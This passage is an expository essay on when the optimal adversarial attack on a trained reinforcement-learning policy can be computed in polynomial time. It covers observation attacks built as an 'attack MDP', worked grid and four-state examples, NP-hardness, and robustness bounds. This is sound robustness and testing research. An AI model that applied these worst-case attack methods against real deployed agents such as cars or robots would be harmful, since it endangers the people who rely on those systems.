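# When the worst attack on a trained reinforcement-learning policy can be computed in polynomial time

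## The question, the model and the meaning of polynomial time

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Training produces a *policy*, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation the program may encounter. Policies trained this way play Atari games and Go, control robots and steer cars.

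An attack on a policy reduces the reward it earns. The attacker can feed the policy false observations, so that it chooses actions suited to the wrong situation, override the chosen actions, or change how the environment responds to them. The attacker always faces some limit. For example, if the policy's observations are images, the attacker may have to keep the change to each pixel very small. The perturbations within the limit form the *allowed set*. The agent that follows the attacked policy is the *victim*, and its *worst-case value* is the reward it can still expect under the most damaging allowed attack.

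Anyone who wants to vouch for a policy needs that worst-case value, and trying a few known attacks does not supply it. If one attack reduces the victim's reward by a tenth, the worst case is at least that bad, but a better attack might eliminate the reward entirely. The question is whether an algorithm, given a fixed policy, its environment and an allowed set, can find the most damaging attack in time polynomial in the size of the input. A short proof shows that this is possible for some kinds of attack, but the problem is NP-hard for others that look barely different.

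The victim here is a policy that has finished training. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) distinguish tampering with the training data from manipulating the inputs of a finished model. The two attacks require different computations. Against a fixed policy, the attacker can find the victim's response to any input by running the policy on it. An attacker who poisons training has to predict how each corrupted example will change the final policy, which is much more complicated, so results about fixed policies do not automatically apply to poisoning.

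### The gradient attacks of 2017

Huang and colleagues were among the first to attack trained policies, using the fast gradient sign method from image classification. The method computes the gradient of a loss $J$ with respect to the input image $x$ and adds $\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$ to the image, which moves every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Their loss measured how far the policy's output was from the action it rated highest, so raising the loss pushed the policy away from that action. On four Atari games, with pixel values between 0 and 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more, although the altered image matched the original once rounded to 8 bits. At the same time, Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, used the same loss on Pong. They found that perturbing the image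 only when the policy's estimate of future reward passed a threshold, in about 120 frames per episode, did far more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 per episode.

That loss does not include total reward. Changing the victim's preferred action may lead it to choose another that is just as good, and at many moments the choice of action matters little. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give an example from Pong in which a perturbation at step 25, with the ball far from the paddle, changed nothing, while one at step 84 made the victim miss the ball. They proposed measuring an attack by how much it reduces the victim's reward, and formulated the corresponding optimisation problem. Over an episode of $L$ steps, the attacker has $2^L$ ways to choose when to strike, and must also choose the perturbations.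 They judged the exact problem too hard and used a heuristic. Two years later, Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, sought the optimal attack itself. They described the gradient attacks as a first-order approximation to it, because those attacks rely on the behaviour of the undisturbed victim and never optimise over whole trajectories.

A count as large as $2^L$ is a poor measure of the problem's difficulty, and the standard theory of sequential decisions explains why.

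### Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model of step-by-step decisions. Its ingredients are a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor:

$$\mathcal M=(S,A,P,r,\gamma).$$

Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking $a$ in $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action.

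A policy assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions,

$$\pi(a\mid s)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{a\in A}\pi(a\mid s)=1,$$

and its value in a state is the reward it expects to collect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100, so the discount factor acts as a rough horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

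The *Bellman equation* replaces this infinite sum with a relation between neighbouring states. The best achievable value $V^*$ satisfies

$$V^{*}(s)=\max_{a\in A}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{*}(s')\Big]\quad\text{for every }s.$$

The optimal value of $s$ is the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value that any action gives. For a fixed policy, an average over the policy's actions replaces the maximum. This gives a system of $|S|$ linear equations in $|S|$ unknowns, which standard linear-algebra routines can solve.

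Grand-Clément (2026) applies the equation to a three-state example in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. From a start state, the agent moves to a good state worth 1 or a bad state worth 0, then returns to the start. Suppose the first action leads to the good state with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and let $\gamma=0.9$. The value of the start state is then $\gamma q/(1-\gamma^2)$, where $q$ is the probability of reaching the good state. This value is 4.26 if the agent always takes the first action and 0.47 if it always takes the second. An attacker who could make the victim take the second action instead of the first in that one state would remove almost nine tenths of its reward.

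An attacker of this sort solves the same equation with a minimum in place of the maximum, and every algorithm below works equally well for minimization. When the attack consists of false observations, the attacker's problem is itself an MDP, which is why the time needed to solve MDPs matters so much here.

### Why an MDP written as tables is easy

Grand-Clément proves that some policy that picks one fixed action in each state is optimal from every starting state, even among policies that can depend on the entire past. There are $|A|^{|S|}$ such fixed-action policies, or $10^{100}$ for a modest model with 100 states and 10 actions. Three classical methods avoid checking them all.

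*Value iteration* starts from any guess $v^0$ for the values and repeatedly puts the current guess into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so after $t$ rounds at most $\gamma^t$ of the original error remains. One round takes on the order of $|S|^2|A|$ arithmetic operations. To bring the error below $\epsilon$, the method needs at most about

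$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\log\frac{\lVert v^1-v^0\rVert_\infty}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)}$$

rounds. For rewards between 0 and 1, a starting guess of zero and a target error of 0.01, that comes to 922 rounds at $\gamma=0.99$ and 11,513 at $\gamma=0.999$.

Dynamic programming also avoids enumerating the $2^L$ attack schedules. It computes the best continuation from each state once and reuses it for every history that leads there, and the number of states stays fixed as histories multiply over time. This works only if the attacker's remaining options depend on the current state alone. If the total number of strikes is capped, as in the attack by Lin and colleagues, the attacker must also keep track of how many strikes are left.

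*Policy iteration* computes the exact values of the current policy by solving the linear system, then switches each state to the action that is best under those values. It repeats these two steps until no switch helps. The final policy is exactly optimal, whereas value iteration only converges toward an optimal policy.

The third method turns the Bellman equation into a *linear program*, the minimisation of a linear function under linear inequalities:

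$$\min_{v}\ \sum_{s}v(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(s)\ \ge\ r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\quad\text{for all }s,a.$$

The constraints require $v(s)$ to be at least as large as the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. If $v$ meets them, value iteration starting from $v$ never increases any value and converges to $V^*$, so $v$ is at least $V^*$ in every state. The smallest vector that meets the constraints is therefore $V^*$. The program has $|S|$ variables and $|S|\,|A|$ constraints, with coefficients taken directly from the tables. Interior-point methods solve any linear program with rational coefficients in polynomial time, so they can solve tabular MDPs in polynomial time for any rational discount factor below 1.

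### Polynomial and strongly polynomial

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which is the number of bits needed to write the input down, including the digits of every probability and reward. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_{\infty}$ Robust MDPs*, define a stricter notion. In a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, the number of arithmetic operations depends only on how many numbers the input contains, not on how many digits they have, and the intermediate numbers must also have polynomial length.

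The discount factor shows why the number of bits in the input matters. Writing $\gamma=1-2^{-k}$ takes a number of bits proportional to $k$. Yet even in an MDP with a single state and a reward of 1 per step, value iteration started from zero needs more than $2^k$ rounds to get within a small fixed error of the answer. Value iteration therefore takes time exponential in the length of its input when $\gamma$ can be anything. If $\gamma$ is fixed, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in its running time is a constant. Linear programming avoids the problem even when $\gamma$ varies, because its running time grows with the number of digits of $\gamma$ rather than with the horizon.

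Stronger results hold for a fixed discount factor. Ye's *A New Complexity Result on Solving the Markov Decision Problem* (2002) gave the first strongly polynomial algorithm, an interior-point method that takes on the order of $n^4\big(\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\log n\big)$ operations for $n$ states. Ye's *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* (2011) then showed that two older methods are also strongly polynomial for a fixed discount factor. These are policy iteration, which dates from 1960, and Dantzig's simplex method, which moves between corners of the region defined by the constraints. Each round of policy iteration shrinks the distance to the optimum by the factor $\gamma$. After a number of rounds that depends only on $\gamma$ and the number of states, at least one bad action in the original policy can never return, because any policy containing it would be too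 far from the optimum. There are at most $|S|\,|A|$ state-action pairs to eliminate, so the bound on the total number of rounds does not depend on the digits of the rewards.

That argument depends on the structure of MDPs. The simplex method has no such guarantee on general linear programs. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that some polytopes have pairs of corners that no path of polynomially many edges connects. For MDPs with deterministic transitions, however, *The Simplex Method is Strongly Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* bounds the number of simplex iterations by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, whatever the discount factor.

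In November 2026, OpenAI removed the need for a fixed discount factor by producing a strongly polynomial algorithm for general linear programming. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding such an algorithm among the two big open problems in optimisation. A tabular discounted MDP is a linear program in which $\gamma$ is just another coefficient, so the algorithm covers it too. This changes little for attacks, because any attack problem that reduces to a tabular MDP was already solvable in polynomial time.

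### Exact and approximate answers

Value iteration gives an *additive* approximation, a number within $\epsilon$ of the true value. Halving $\epsilon$ takes only a few extra rounds, and for most purposes the result is as good as exact. However, the policy read off from these values can be further from optimal than the values are from the truth. Grand-Clément's bound allows it to fall short by $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, values accurate to 0.01 guarantee a policy only to within 1.98 of optimal, on a scale that runs to 100. An attacker can therefore have a near-perfect estimate of the worst-case value but an attack that falls noticeably short of it.

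An additive error bound is also uninformative for small quantities. If a victim's worst-case value is 0.004, an estimate with error 0.01 is not precise enough to distinguish it from zero. Asadi and colleagues give this as a reason to want exact algorithms. They argue that value iteration easily gives additive guarantees, but that it is harder to guarantee a given fraction of the optimum.

### NP-hardness and reductions

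Complexity theory mostly studies yes-or-no questions. The attack problem can be put in this form by fixing a threshold $\tau$ and asking whether some allowed attack lowers the victim's value to $\tau$ or below. An algorithm that answers this question can also find the worst-case value by binary search over $\tau$.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. If the attack consists of one fixed choice per state in a tabular model, the attack serves as the proof. A computer checks it by solving one linear system and comparing the result with $\tau$.

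The standard example of an NP problem is 3-SAT. The input is a logical formula such as $(x_1\lor x_2\lor\lnot x_3)\land(\lnot x_1\lor x_3\lor x_4)$, in which each bracket joins three variables or their negations by "or", and the brackets are joined by "and". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. Every problem in NP translates into 3-SAT in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP.

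To prove an attack problem NP-hard, one gives a *reduction*, a polynomial-time procedure that turns any 3-SAT formula into an MDP, a policy, an allowed set and a threshold, such that an attack reaches the threshold exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. A polynomial-time algorithm for the attack would then solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. The reduction has to go from the known hard problem to the attack problem, because translating the attack into a hard problem doesn't show that the attack is hard. Lin and colleagues wrote their attack as a mixed-integer program, a type of problem that is NP-hard in general. This showed that a solver for such programs could in principle find the attack, but many easy problems can also be written as mixed-integer programs. A huge search space doesn't prove hardness either, since an ordinary MDP has $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic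 policies and an optimal one can still be found in polynomial time.

NP-hardness is also a worst-case property. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly in polynomial time, but the particular instance a tester needs to solve may still be easy.

Researchers used to infer from many hardness proofs that a problem needs exponential time. They relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c>0$. An economical reduction from 3-SAT then gave its target problem a similar lower bound. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that takes time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, up to a polynomial factor, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm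 for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, found by an internal Claude model. P versus NP remains open and NP-hardness results still stand, but they do not prove that a problem needs exponential time. The travelling salesman problem and many other NP problems did not become faster to solve, because translating them into 3-SAT uses too many variables. 3-SAT did not become faster in practice either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers anything a computer could store.

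### What counts as the input

Whether an algorithm runs in polynomial time depends on how the input is described, because running time is measured against the input's length. So far the input has been an *explicit description*, meaning full tables of transition probabilities and rewards, plus a table for the victim's policy. A model with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10 million transition probabilities, and one round of value iteration passes over them once. The work is modest relative to an input that long.

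Almost no environment of practical interest comes in this form. A *compact description* is a program, circuit or neural network that computes transitions and rewards on request. An environment made of 50 on-off switches has $2^{50}$ states, about a quadrillion, though the rules for flipping them may fit on a page. The image policies that Huang and colleagues attacked took four frames of 84 by 84 pixels as input. At 256 grey levels per pixel, the number of possible inputs has about 68,000 digits. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states can therefore take time exponential in the length of the program that generates them.

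The same attack problem can be solvable in polynomial time when its input is given as a table and hard when its input is given as a program. The claim that the optimal attack "is just an MDP" is true but can be useless for a large neural network, because it leaves out the size of the MDP.

The allowed set needs the same care, even when the rest of the model is a table. Suppose the attacker may shift each transition probability out of a state by at most 0.05, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. A nominal distribution and the single number 0.05 describe the whole set. But the set is a polytope, and Asadi and colleagues point out that it can have exponentially many corners. If each corner were listed as a separate move for the attacker, an algorithm that is polynomial in the length of the list could take exponential time in the size of the original input. To stay polynomial in the original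 input, an algorithm has to find the most damaging corner without listing them all.

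## Falsifying what the policy observes

In an *observation attack*, the attacker shows the victim a false state without changing the true one. The Atari attacks of 2017 did this by altering the pixels that reached the policy, which does not move the ball in the game. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS readings. If a reading is wrong, the car may hit a wall by making a turn that would have been safe at the reported position.

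At each step of the attack, the environment is in a true state $s$. The attacker sees $s$ and picks a false state $\bar s$ from the allowed set $B(s)$. The victim receives only $\bar s$ and draws an action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot\mid\bar s)$. The environment then gives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state with probabilities $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$, so the reward and the transition both depend on the true state. The allowed set normally includes $s$ itself, so the attacker can also leave the observation unchanged.

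### The attack MDP

Because $\pi$ is fixed, the attacker can work out what each lie will do, up to the victim's own randomness. Averaging over the victim's possible actions gives

$$\bar P(s'\mid s,\bar s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid\bar s)\,P(s'\mid s,a),\qquad \bar r(s,\bar s)=-\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid\bar s)\,r(s,a).$$

The first expression is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ when the attacker shows $\bar s$. The second is the attacker's reward, the negative of the victim's expected reward in that step. Together they define an ordinary MDP, the *attack MDP*. It has the same states and discount factor as the original, and its actions in state $s$ are the false states in $B(s)$.

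A deterministic policy in the attack MDP is a rule $\chi$ that gives a false state for every true state, which is exactly an attack. Under this attack the victim behaves in state $s$ as if its policy were $\pi(\cdot\mid\chi(s))$, and Russo and Proutiere write $\pi\circ\chi$ for this altered policy. The attacker's reward is minus the victim's at every step, so the totals are also opposite:

$$\bar V^{\chi}(s)=-V^{\pi\circ\chi}(s).$$

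An attack that maximises the attacker's value therefore minimises the victim's. This completes the proof that the optimal attack is the solution of an MDP.

Russo and Proutiere published this construction in 2019. The following year, Zhang and colleagues proved as a lemma that for any fixed policy $\pi$ and any allowed sets, there is an MDP with the same states whose optimal policy is the optimal attack on $\pi$. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists both papers among the few that had found provably optimal attacks, all of which were observation attacks.

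The two versions differ in two details, neither of which changes the optimal attack. Russo and Proutiere leave forbidden lies out of the attacker's action set, while Zhang and colleagues allow every state as a lie but heavily penalize the forbidden ones. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, any penalty below −19 is enough, because a single forbidden lie then loses the attacker more reward than all later steps could recover. Zhang and colleagues also let the reward depend on the next state, so their formula for the attacker's reward weights each action by the probability that it led to that state.

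Standard results about MDPs therefore apply to the attacker. Some optimal attack is deterministic, depends only on the current state, and does the most damage from every starting state, so the attacker gains nothing by randomising the false observations or remembering earlier parts of the episode. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker without memory whose rule never changes, and left other attackers to future work. For a fixed policy, the standard MDP theorem already covers those attackers, because even an attacker with perfect memory is choosing actions in the same attack MDP.

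This argument relies on the *victim* having no memory. If the victim's action depends on its last three observations, a false observation also affects the next two decisions, so the attacker's state has to include the victim's recent observations. McMahan and colleagues show that the attack MDP is still polynomial in the size of the environment and of the policy, provided the policy is given as an explicit table from histories to action probabilities. With 1,000 states and a memory of three observations, that table has a billion rows.

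### Computing the worst case

Let $W(s)$ be the worst-case value, the smallest value that any allowed attack can leave the victim from state $s$. Flipping the sign in the attack MDP's Bellman equation gives

$$W(s)=\min_{\bar s\in B(s)}\ \sum_{a}\pi(a\mid\bar s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W(s')\Big].$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that value iteration solves this equation just as it solves the ordinary one. In each round, their algorithm tries every allowed false observation for each state and keeps the lowest resulting value for that state.

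The algorithm never has to build the full table of $\bar P$, which could hold $|S|^3$ numbers, or a billion for a model with 1,000 states. In each round it can first compute the expression in square brackets for every state and action, which takes on the order of $|S|^2|A|$ operations. It can then average those numbers with the weights $\pi(a\mid\bar s)$ for every allowed false observation, which takes at most the same order of operations. Finding the worst attack on a policy therefore takes roughly as much computation as finding the best policy.

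Linear programming gives the exact answer. The worst-case value is the solution of

$$\max_v\ \sum_s v(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(s)\le\sum_a\pi(a\mid\bar s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]\quad\text{for all }s\text{ and }\bar s\in B(s).$$

This program has $|S|$ variables and at most $|S|^2$ constraints, and its coefficients are computed from the tables by multiplication and addition. So if the description is explicit and the discount factor is rational, an attacker can compute the optimal observation attack in polynomial time.

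A deterministic victim makes the problem smaller still. Two false observations that trigger the same action have the same effect, so the attacker only needs to know which actions it can trigger in each state. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact to build an attack that treats a false observation as a change of policy, from $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ to $\pi(\cdot\mid\bar s)$, and searches over those changes. An Atari policy reads about 28,000 pixel values but chooses among at most 18 actions, so the search has far fewer options to compare. The attacker still has to find an image that triggers the chosen action. If the policy is a table, the attacker can look through the rows for the observations in $B(s)$.

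### An attack that has to wait

A model with four states shows what the optimal attack does that simpler ones miss. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | right | 1 | $s_2$ |
| $s_1$ | up | 0 | $g$ |
| $s_2$ | right | 0 | $p$ |
| $s_2$ | up | 0 | $g$ |
| $g$ | any | 1 | $g$ |
| $p$ | any | −1 | $p$ |

The good state $g$ pays 1 per step forever, so it is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$. The bad state $p$ is worth −10. The victim plays right in $s_1$ and up in $s_2$. From $s_2$ it earns nothing on the first step and then enters $g$, for a total value of $0.9\times10=9$. From $s_1$ the total value is $1+0.9\times9=9.1$. This policy is optimal, since playing up in $s_1$ would give 9 and playing right in $s_2$ would give −9.

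When the true state is $s_1$ or $s_2$, the attacker may show the victim either one. It cannot do anything in $g$ or $p$. If it shows $s_2$ when the true state is $s_1$, the victim plays up, and if it shows $s_1$ when the true state is $s_2$, the victim plays right.

Suppose the attacker minimises the victim's next reward. In $s_1$ that reward is 1 if the attacker tells the truth and 0 if it lies, so the attacker lies. The victim plays up, enters $g$ and collects $0+0.9\times10=9$. The attack lowers the victim's return by 0.1 and sends it to $g$, the only state where the attacker can do no further harm.

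To find the optimal attack, start with $s_2$. The truth leaves the victim 9 and a lie leaves it $0+0.9\times(-10)=-9$, so the attacker lies there and $W(s_2)=-9$. In $s_1$, a lie still leaves 9. The truth now leaves

$$1+0.9\times W(s_2)=1-8.1=-7.1.$$

The optimal attacker therefore reports $s_1$ accurately, lets the victim collect its reward of 1, and falsifies the observation one step later. This lowers the victim's value from 9.1 to −7.1, a loss of 16.2, while the greedy attack causes a loss of only 0.1.

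A greedy attack can even help a victim whose policy is not optimal. If the reward for playing right in $s_1$ were only 0.5 and the victim still played it, the victim's value without an attack would be 8.6. The greedy attacker would again falsify the observation in $s_1$, raising that value to 9.

### Why the victim's own value estimates mislead the attacker

Replacing the next reward with the victim's long-run value for each action doesn't fix the problem. Without an attack, right is worth 9.1 in $s_1$ and up is worth 9, so an attacker who wants the victim to take the less valuable action still lies in $s_1$. The attacker also lies in $s_2$, but a victim that starts in $s_1$ never gets there, so the result is again 9.

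The figure of 9.1 wrongly assumes that the victim will see the truth in $s_2$. Once the attacker plans to lie there, playing right in $s_1$ is worth −7.1. Policy iteration on the attack MDP makes this correction automatically. If it starts from no attack, its first round produces the attack that lies in both states. It then evaluates that attack, which gives $s_2$ a value of −9, and in its second round switches $s_1$ to the truth. An attack based on the unattacked victim's values is equivalent to stopping after the first round, so Russo and Proutiere's criticism of the gradient attacks, that they only approximate the optimum, also applies to attacks that use long-run values in this way.

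*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) uses the word *myopic* for attackers who choose perturbations from the current observation and the victim's policy, without regard to future states and actions. Sun and colleagues sort the common heuristics into four types:

- making the victim's best action less likely
- making its worst action more likely
- minimising the value of its action, as estimated for the unattacked victim
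- changing its action probabilities as much as possible

For each type, they construct a small MDP in which the heuristic can miss the optimal attack. In the first, as in the example above, the victim's better route leads through a state where the attacker can do more damage. The optimal attacker therefore makes the victim's best action more likely, while the heuristic makes it less likely. In the $s_1$/$s_2$ example, all four heuristics falsify the observation in both states if they evaluate actions using the unattacked victim's values, and they leave the victim with 9.

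How much the optimal attack improves on a heuristic one depends on the environment. Russo and Proutiere computed attacks exactly on a 6 by 6 grid, where the victim loses 1 per step until it reaches one of two opposite corners and the attacker may report a position one cell away from the true one. Under the optimal attack, the victim never reached a goal when it started from 27 of the 34 non-goal cells. An attack modelled on that of Huang and colleagues achieved this from only 10 cells, while one that pushed the victim towards the action with the lowest estimated value achieved it from 26. An attacker here would therefore do almost as well with the second heuristic, but a tester would have to compute the optimal attack to know that.

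An observation attack can succeed even when the policy uses no neural network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, solved a small grid world exactly, with the policy stored as a table. Without an attack, the agent walked to its target. When the attacker could report any of the four neighbouring cells as the agent's position, the optimal attack made the agent run into a trap repeatedly. The researchers distinguish this weakness in the policy itself from the better-known tendency of neural networks to make errors on slightly altered images. Eliminating those errors would not fix the weakness in the policy.

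### Why planning ahead stays cheap

The optimal attacker considers consequences arbitrarily far into the future and has up to $|S|^{|S|}$ attacks to choose from. Dynamic programming finds the best one without enumerating them all, as in any tabular MDP.

In the example, value iteration starts from zero, and each pass over the table lets the attacker look one step further ahead, so round $k$ gives the best attack for an attacker who looks $k$ steps ahead. In the first round, telling the truth in $s_1$ leaves the policy a return of 1 and lying leaves it 0, so the attacker lies. In the second, the truth leaves 1 and a lie leaves 0.9, so the attacker still lies. By the third, the losses in $p$ have propagated back through $s_2$, and the truth leaves 0.19 while a lie leaves 1.71. From then on, the attacker tells the truth in $s_1$.

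The method works only if the attacker can choose the false observation in each state independently. If the choice in $s_1$ restricted the choices available in $s_2$, the minimum in the Bellman equation could not be taken separately in each state. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) makes the same point with gradients. The effect of a small change to the perturbation in one state depends on how often the process visits that state, so the search for the strongest attack splits into a search in each state. The values must still be updated as the attack changes in other states, as the example shows. A GPS unit whose error is always the same distance in the same direction would not give an attacker this freedom, because choosing the error in one place would fix it everywhere.

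### How much a smooth policy can lose

Even without computing an attack, one can limit its damage by looking at how sharply the policy changes between a state and its permitted substitutes. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Let

$$\alpha=\max_{s}\ \max_{\bar s\in B(s)}\ \lVert\pi(\cdot\mid s)-\pi(\cdot\mid\bar s)\rVert_{TV}$$

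be the largest change in the victim's action probabilities that any allowed lie can cause, and let no reward exceed $R$ in absolute value. Russo and Proutiere prove that for every allowed attack $\chi$,

$$\lVert V^{\pi}-V^{\pi\circ\chi}\rVert_\infty\ \le\ \frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\big(R+\gamma\lVert V^{\pi}\rVert_\infty\big),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute value over all states. If the total variation distance between $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ and $\pi(\cdot\mid\bar s)$ is never more than $L$ times the distance between the two states, and the attacker can move the observation by at most $\epsilon$, then $L\epsilon$ can replace $\alpha$.

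The proof compares a single step with and without the attack. Changing the action probabilities by $\alpha$ changes the expected immediate reward by at most $2\alpha R$. It changes the expected value of the next state by at most $2\alpha\lVert V^\pi\rVert_\infty$, and the attack may also have lowered the values of the next states themselves. If $D$ is the largest loss in any state, then

$$D\le 2\alpha R+\gamma\big(2\alpha\lVert V^\pi\rVert_\infty+D\big),$$

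and solving for $D$ gives the bound.

In Russo and Proutiere's conference slides the bound has a simpler form. No value exceeds $R/(1-\gamma)$, which gives

$$\lVert V^{\pi}-V^{\pi\circ\chi}\rVert_\infty\le\frac{2R\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Zhang and colleagues derive a similar bound using a different argument. One term of their printed constant is missing a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and restoring it gives this same expression.

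The denominator is squared because of two separate effects. A small chance of a wrong action recurs at every step over a horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$, and a single wrong action can reduce the victim's future return by up to $2R/(1-\gamma)$. Both can happen at once. For example, a victim with $\gamma=0.99$ might receive a reward of 1 per step as long as it stays where it is, while an allowed false observation gives it a 0.001 chance per step of falling into a state where the reward is −1 forever. The bound allows a loss of 20, and the actual loss is about 18, so there is little room to tighten the bound for some environments.

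This bound covers every attack in the allowed set, including the optimal one, and is informative when $\alpha$ is small enough. Its simpler form doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities. But the victim's value lies between $-R/(1-\gamma)$ and $R/(1-\gamma)$, so no attack can reduce it by more than $2R/(1-\gamma)$. The simpler form improves on that trivial limit only if $\alpha<1-\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this means that no allowed falsified observation can shift the victim's action probabilities by as much as one percentage point in any state, including states the victim rarely visits.

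Deterministic policies with a finite list of actions can almost never meet this condition. For them, $\alpha$ is 0 if no allowed false observation changes the action, and 1 otherwise. In the $s_1$/$s_2$ example, $\alpha$ is 1 and the bound permits a loss of 200. The trivial limit is 20, and the true maximum loss is 18, a drop from 9 to −9 in $s_2$. A large bound also doesn't prove that the policy is fragile. If right and up had led to the same place with the same reward, $\alpha$ would still be 1, but no attack would have reduced the policy's reward.

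A small bound limits only how much value the victim can lose to an attack. In a three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, the best policy has a value of 100 without an attack and 0 under the optimal attack. A policy that flips a coin in every state has $\alpha=0$ and a value of only 50, which it keeps under any attack.

If a model is small enough to write out as tables, the exact worst-case value can be computed in polynomial time, so there is little reason to rely on the bound. The bound is more useful when the state space is too large for tables and the designer can control smoothness directly. Zhang and colleagues use their version to justify a training penalty on differences between $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ and $\pi(\cdot\mid\bar s)$.

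Total variation is a poor measure when actions are continuous, such as the torque on a robot's joint. A deterministic policy that outputs a torque of 1.000 in one state and 1.001 in its neighbour has a total variation distance of 1 between them, although the robot will hardly move differently. Russo and Proutiere cite their bound to explain why smooth policies for continuous control resisted attacks better in their experiments, but for deterministic policies of this sort the formula itself gives no useful number. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move and so treats nearby actions as nearly the same. Suppose the policy changes by at most $L_\pi$ per unit of change in the observation, and the transition probabilities by at most $L_P$ per unit of change in the action. Then an attacker who moves each observation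 by at most $\epsilon$ can shift the discounted distribution of visited states by a total variation distance of at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,L_P\,L_\pi\,\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

This limits where the victim goes, but limiting the lost reward also requires knowing how quickly the reward changes with the action. The assumption about $L_P$ also excludes environments where a tiny difference in action can lead to very different outcomes, such as clearing a ledge or falling off it.

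## Attacking states, observations, actions and rewards together

An attacker who can falsify a robot's camera image may also be able to push the robot or tamper with its motors. McMahan and colleagues compute the optimal attack for someone who can do any combination of these things. They distinguish four kinds of attack:

- A *state attack* changes the true state of the environment.
- An observation attack changes what the victim sees and leaves the true state alone.
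- An *action attack* replaces the action the victim has chosen.
- A *reward attack* changes the reward reported to the victim.

Their model also covers environments that hide part of the state. In state $s$, the environment produces an observation $o$ with probability $Z(o\mid s)$, and the victim chooses its action based only on the observation. For the victim, this is a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), and good policies for POMDPs are hard to find. The attacker has an easier problem because it sees the true state and the victim's policy is fixed.

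### Four moments in every step

McMahan and colleagues split each time step into four moments. At the *state moment*, the attacker sees the state $s$ and may replace it with another state $\hat s$. The environment actually enters $\hat s$ and produces an observation there. At the *observation moment*, the attacker sees that observation and may show the victim $\hat o$ instead. The victim then draws an action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot\mid\hat o)$. At the *action moment*, the attacker sees $a$ and may substitute $\hat a$. The environment carries out $\hat a$ and produces a reward $r$. At the *reward moment*, the attacker sees $r$ and may report $\hat r$ instead, and the environment moves to its next state.

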